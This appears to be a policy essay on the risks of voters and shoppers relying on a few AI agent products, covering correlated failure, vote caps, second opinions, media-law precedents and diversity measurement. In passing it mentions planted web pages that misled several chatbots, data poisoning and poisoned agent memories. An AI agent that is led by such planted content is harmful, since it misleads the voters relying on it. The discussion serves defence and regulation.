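A small correlation removes most of the benefit. At $r = 0.1$, the chance that more than half of the decisions go wrong is 0.5%. Above about $r = 0.2$, the ten products are worse than the single one even by this measure, because a common cause makes them all fail together more than 1% of the time.

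The single product is better for shopping, where the average loss matters most, because it leads to a fifth as many bad purchases. But this comparison leaves out the risk that a monopoly would sell its recommendations to the highest bidder.

For elections, the answer depends on how close the race is. Suppose 10% of voters let an agent choose for them. If they all use one product, its failure could shift the margin by up to 20 percentage points, enough to overturn a comfortable win. If they are spread evenly over ten products, one failure could shift it by at most two points. In a race closer than two points, though, any one of the ten could change the result, and the chance that at least one fails is 40%. Variety therefore helps protect clear majorities, but protecting close races depends more on how well each product is defended.

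### Menus, public models and choice screens

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Andrew Hall urges AI companies to offer a range of ideologically different models, so that people can pick one that reflects their values instead of a supposedly neutral one. Fund managers have tried something similar. Since 2021, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have let some investors choose a voting policy from a menu that includes standard, environmental and faith-based options. Few investors in Vanguard's pilot chose one. Fulay and colleagues explain that proxy advisers design these policies, so an investor can switch to a policy with a different outlook and still depend on the same firm.

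A single product could also present several outlooks. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) considers it probably best for a model giving voting advice to answer with a range of reasonable views. The paper also discusses a model that adapts its advice to the user's leaning. Either design might reduce a built-in slant, but a false page about a ballot measure could still mislead everyone who used the product.

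Publicly owned models could add variety because their owners have different incentives from companies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see open models, whose weights anyone can download, as a counterweight to the big companies, because a country or group of countries with enough computing power could run and adapt its own. In 2025, Switzerland's public universities trained an open model, Apertus, from scratch. Training from scratch matters for data poisoning because a government that adapts someone else's model inherits whatever that model learned in pretraining. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that most institutions will probably stay with the default product because the big companies offer better support and contracts.

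They also want public agencies to use several providers and to be able to switch between them without rebuilding their systems. The equivalent for consumers would be a portable profile, so that someone who leaves ChatGPT doesn't have to teach a new agent their views. But the profile would carry any poisoned memories with it, so people would need to see and edit it before another product imported it.

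Choice screens make people pick a product instead of accepting a default. EU law already requires them for search engines on Android phones, yet Google still handles roughly nine in ten European searches. The order of the list matters too, as it does on the website that ranks DAO delegates by voting power. Messias and Ide studied discussions in 14 DAOs and found that delegates often didn't share the priorities of the people who chose them. A choice screen for agents could let people sort the candidates by how well they match the user, an option the delegate website lacked.

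### Caps on delegated votes

People who each choose the best delegate can still make the group's decisions worse. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) considers voters who keep looking for someone more competent and delegate to that person, until a few people hold most of the votes. If 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one expert who is right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 80%.

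*Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) shows that choosing delegates by their average competence can do harm when a later event, such as a misleading report, affects some voters' judgment more than others'. An agent that is usually the most accurate could therefore be the worst one to ask in the hours after a fake video appears.

A cap would limit the share of votes that any one agent may cast. If no product holds more than a share $c$, then

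$$H = \sum_i s_i^2 \le c\sum_i s_i = c$$

so a 10% cap guarantees at least ten effective targets when failures are independent. At $r = 0.4$, it guarantees only 2.2.

The idea comes from work on liquid democracy, in which people either vote themselves or delegate to someone who may pass the vote on. Germany's Pirate Party adopted a platform for this in 2010. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) recounts that one member who held no party office gathered so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* reported his "vote was like a decree". *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) found that the party's "super-voters" mostly sided with the majority and didn't use all the power they had. This is little comfort with AI agents, because an attacker who controls an agent's vote has no reason to hold back.

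Gölz and colleagues nevertheless decided against caps, because people can get around them by copying a popular delegate's ballot. The delegate keeps the same influence, but it no longer appears in the records. Likewise, someone whose favourite agent had reached its cap could ask it for advice and then cast their own vote.

One proposal is to have people name two delegates they trust and let software choose between them, so that the largest number of people represented by any one delegate stays small. In the proposal's model, people join one at a time and pick delegates at random from those already there. If each person names one delegate, that largest number grows at least as fast as some power of the number of people, $t^\beta$. With two choices, it grows only in proportion to $\log\log t$, which hardly increases. A third choice adds little. The gain would be smaller with only a handful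 of agent products, and someone whose two choices ran on the same model would add no real variety.

Voters could also split their votes. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) suggests rewarding them for it. Someone who divides a vote equally among four delegates would give each half a vote, for a total of two votes. With AI agents, a company could exploit this by selling one model under four names.

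The method in *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) lets voters rank backup delegates and add their own ballot in case all the delegates fail. Delegations stay secret until the count, so voters can't choose a delegate just because many others have. When popular delegates failed in simulations based on real voting data, the method cut the share of lost votes from 26% to 3%. Li and Pournaras point out that many voters may delegate to the same AI model, and say that their method would work for machine delegates too. But a vote counts as lost here only if nobody casts it. A manipulated agent still votes, so the backups wouldn't take over unless someone noticed the manipulation first.

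Caps may be unnecessary if people can suspend a delegation and vote for themselves, according to *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026). If each person in a chain delegates with probability $p$, even an endless chain adds at most $p/(1-p)$ expected votes to the person at the end of it, or one vote when $p = 0.5$. This doesn't help much with agent products, because a million people who delegate directly to one agent form a million short chains, which give the agent an expected $p$ million votes. Habermolt's users rarely corrected their agents, so $p$ could be close to 1.

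Enforcing a cap also requires records of which agent cast each vote. DAOs could keep such records, and perhaps fund managers could too. In a secret ballot, nobody can count how many people followed the same chatbot.

### Asking a second agent

Voters can consult more than one agent without a law requiring it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public institutions do something similar by running several models on the same input and looking for disagreements.

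Suppose two agents each answer 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. When the first is wrong, the second repeats the mistake with probability $p + r(1-p)$, where $p$ is the error rate and $r$ is the correlation between their errors. So the second agent exposes 95% of the first one's mistakes if their errors are independent, 57% if $r = 0.4$, and only 22% if $r = 0.77$, the correlation Spiro measured between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one.

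People may give a better second opinion than another chatbot. In the same test, human forecasters' combined predictions had an error score of 0.084, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.161 for the best model. Those models are old, and the forecasters were unusually skilled. Still, a local newspaper or civic voter guide is less likely than another chatbot to rely on the same planted page. If it disagrees with the voter's agent, the voter knows that something needs checking, but not which answer is right.

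### What earlier rules achieved

Media law offers the closest precedent for a variety requirement. German law presumes that a broadcaster has too much power over public opinion once it reaches 30% of viewers. In 2006, regulators stopped the newspaper publisher Axel Springer from buying ProSiebenSat.1, whose channels had about 22%. They converted Springer's newspapers and other media into an equivalent share of viewers, which brought the total to 42%. In 2014, Germany's highest administrative court ruled that the regulators had overstepped the law. A regulator that tried to combine chatbot visits, AI summaries and built-in assistants into one market share would face the same difficulty.

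According to MOM Deutschland (2025), a project that tracks media ownership, the European Media Freedom Act now requires every EU country to assess how media mergers affect the variety of opinion. Merger rules would have done little about ChatGPT, which became dominant without buying a rival. In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, Van Drunen (2026) criticises another part of the Act, which protects journalism by giving duties to platforms. This may strengthen the platforms' hold over the press, and Van Drunen calls for changes to market structure instead. A variety rule that relied on AI companies to certify their own independence would have the same weakness.

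Regulators of proxy advisers have focused on disclosure and conflicts of interest, not on the number of advisers. In 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that would have made the firms disclose conflicts and show companies their advice. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the SEC had exceeded its authority. According to Hall, ISS and Glass Lewis still dominate the market, despite a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general and a hostile congressional hearing. Large clients such as JPMorgan have done more to reduce dependence on the two firms by building their own systems. Glass Lewis has said that in 2027 it will replace its single set of recommendations with several perspectives, but these will all come from the same company.

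### Arguments against a requirement

A serious objection is that small companies may be easier to attack, which the comparison of one strong product with ten weak ones already takes into account. Governments could respond with a minimum security standard. If it cut each small product's failure rate from 5% to 2%, the chance that more than half of decisions go wrong would be 0.8% at $r = 0.4$, slightly lower than the single product's 1%. The average loss would still be twice as high. The standard should specify results and let companies choose the method, because if they all bought the same filter, a page that got past it would reach all their users.

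Variety also achieves little if one attack works on every model. This is a problem with planted web pages, since chatbots from three competing companies cited the Ballot Brief. Using different search indexes and sources would help more against planted pages than using different models. Other attacks depend on the model. For example, the desk mat's new title helped it much more with GPT-4.1 than with Gemini. An attacker who has to test wording on ten different products also has more work to do, even if some version eventually works on each.

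People might use the choice to find an agent that flatters them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that personalised conversations can harden people's views in private, where nobody challenges them. Partisan agents would also help attackers choose their victims. Someone who wanted to discourage one party's supporters from voting would only need to mislead the agent those supporters use. Defenders of choice can reply that people already pick newspapers this way, and that an openly conservative or progressive agent is more honest than a slanted one that claims to be neutral. A rule could also require partisan agents to present the best opposing argument. Recommendations published by die medienanstalten (2026), Germany's state media regulators, include a similar duty for search engines and social networks to show minority and opposing views as well as those the user shares.

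The hardest objection is that the state would have to define variety. A government that decides which outlooks deserve an agent can leave out its critics, and officials could call a market varied because it contained five agents that all supported them. The best reply is to regulate what products depend on, not the opinions they express. A court can determine as a matter of fact whether two products use the same search index, but not whether the market contains enough conservatism. This approach wouldn't guarantee a range of political views, but I think the tradeoff is worth it.

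### How could a regulator measure variety?

A regulator could begin by requiring each product to disclose its owner, model, search index and main data suppliers. It could then test products with the same set of planted claims, on private copies of the web, and record which ones fail together. With a separate correlation $r_{ij}$ for each pair of products, and $r_{ii} = 1$, the effective number becomes

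$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \sum_j s_i s_j r_{ij}}$$

Suppose three products have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. The two larger ones share a search index and have a correlation of 0.8, while every other pair has a correlation of 0.2. The effective number is 1.46. If a fourth brand on the shared index takes 10 percentage points of market share from the largest product, the effective number rises only to 1.50. If the second product instead moves to its own index and its correlation with the first falls to 0.2, the effective number rises to 1.98. A rule based on this measure would reward changing the index much more than adding a brand.

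The test wouldn't need to be very large. If two products each accept 5% of 1,000 planted claims, they should both accept the same two or three if their errors are independent, and more than 20 if their errors are correlated at $r = 0.4$. The regulator would have to repeat the test for each route of attack and keep changing the claims, because otherwise companies would prepare for the claims they knew.

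A cheaper indicator might show which products to test first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file-compression program. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$, the distance between two texts is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

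Texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the distance between them is small. After correcting for character frequency, the researchers compared these distances with the models' mistakes on ten benchmarks. The score for shared failures, adjusted for chance, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the answers showed no such pattern (0.141 and 0.139). The link was consistent across the benchmarks, but with a correlation of about −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning, it is too weak to establish that two particular products are independent. The models also answered without web search, the route by which most planted pages would reach them.

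An average can also hide a group that every product serves badly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes an existing measure of how far separate systems exclude the same people. In the ISD study, questions in Spanish got worse answers than questions in English, and a regulator could use the same idea to check whether every product serves Spanish-speaking voters badly.

### Does any law require it?

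In October 2025, the German states' joint broadcasting commission (Rundfunkkommission) considered options for bringing chatbots under media law, set out in its *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025). For AI services, these include compulsory links to sources, checks of answers against reliable sources, and responsibility for what the AI generates. The paper also raises the possibility of general diversity duties for services that lead people to journalism, but its AI proposals would not require different models, owners or search indexes.

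Even these ideas are some way from becoming law. Meese (2025), in *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*, explains that the states have split the reform into two parts. The June 2026 draft in the Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) covers the first part, which mainly puts EU laws into effect. The states intend to deal with AI services in the second part.

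Neither the EU rules nor the German plans require a variety of AI agents, though a bill elsewhere may go further. The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't limit ChatGPT's share of the market or require that voters' agents fail independently.
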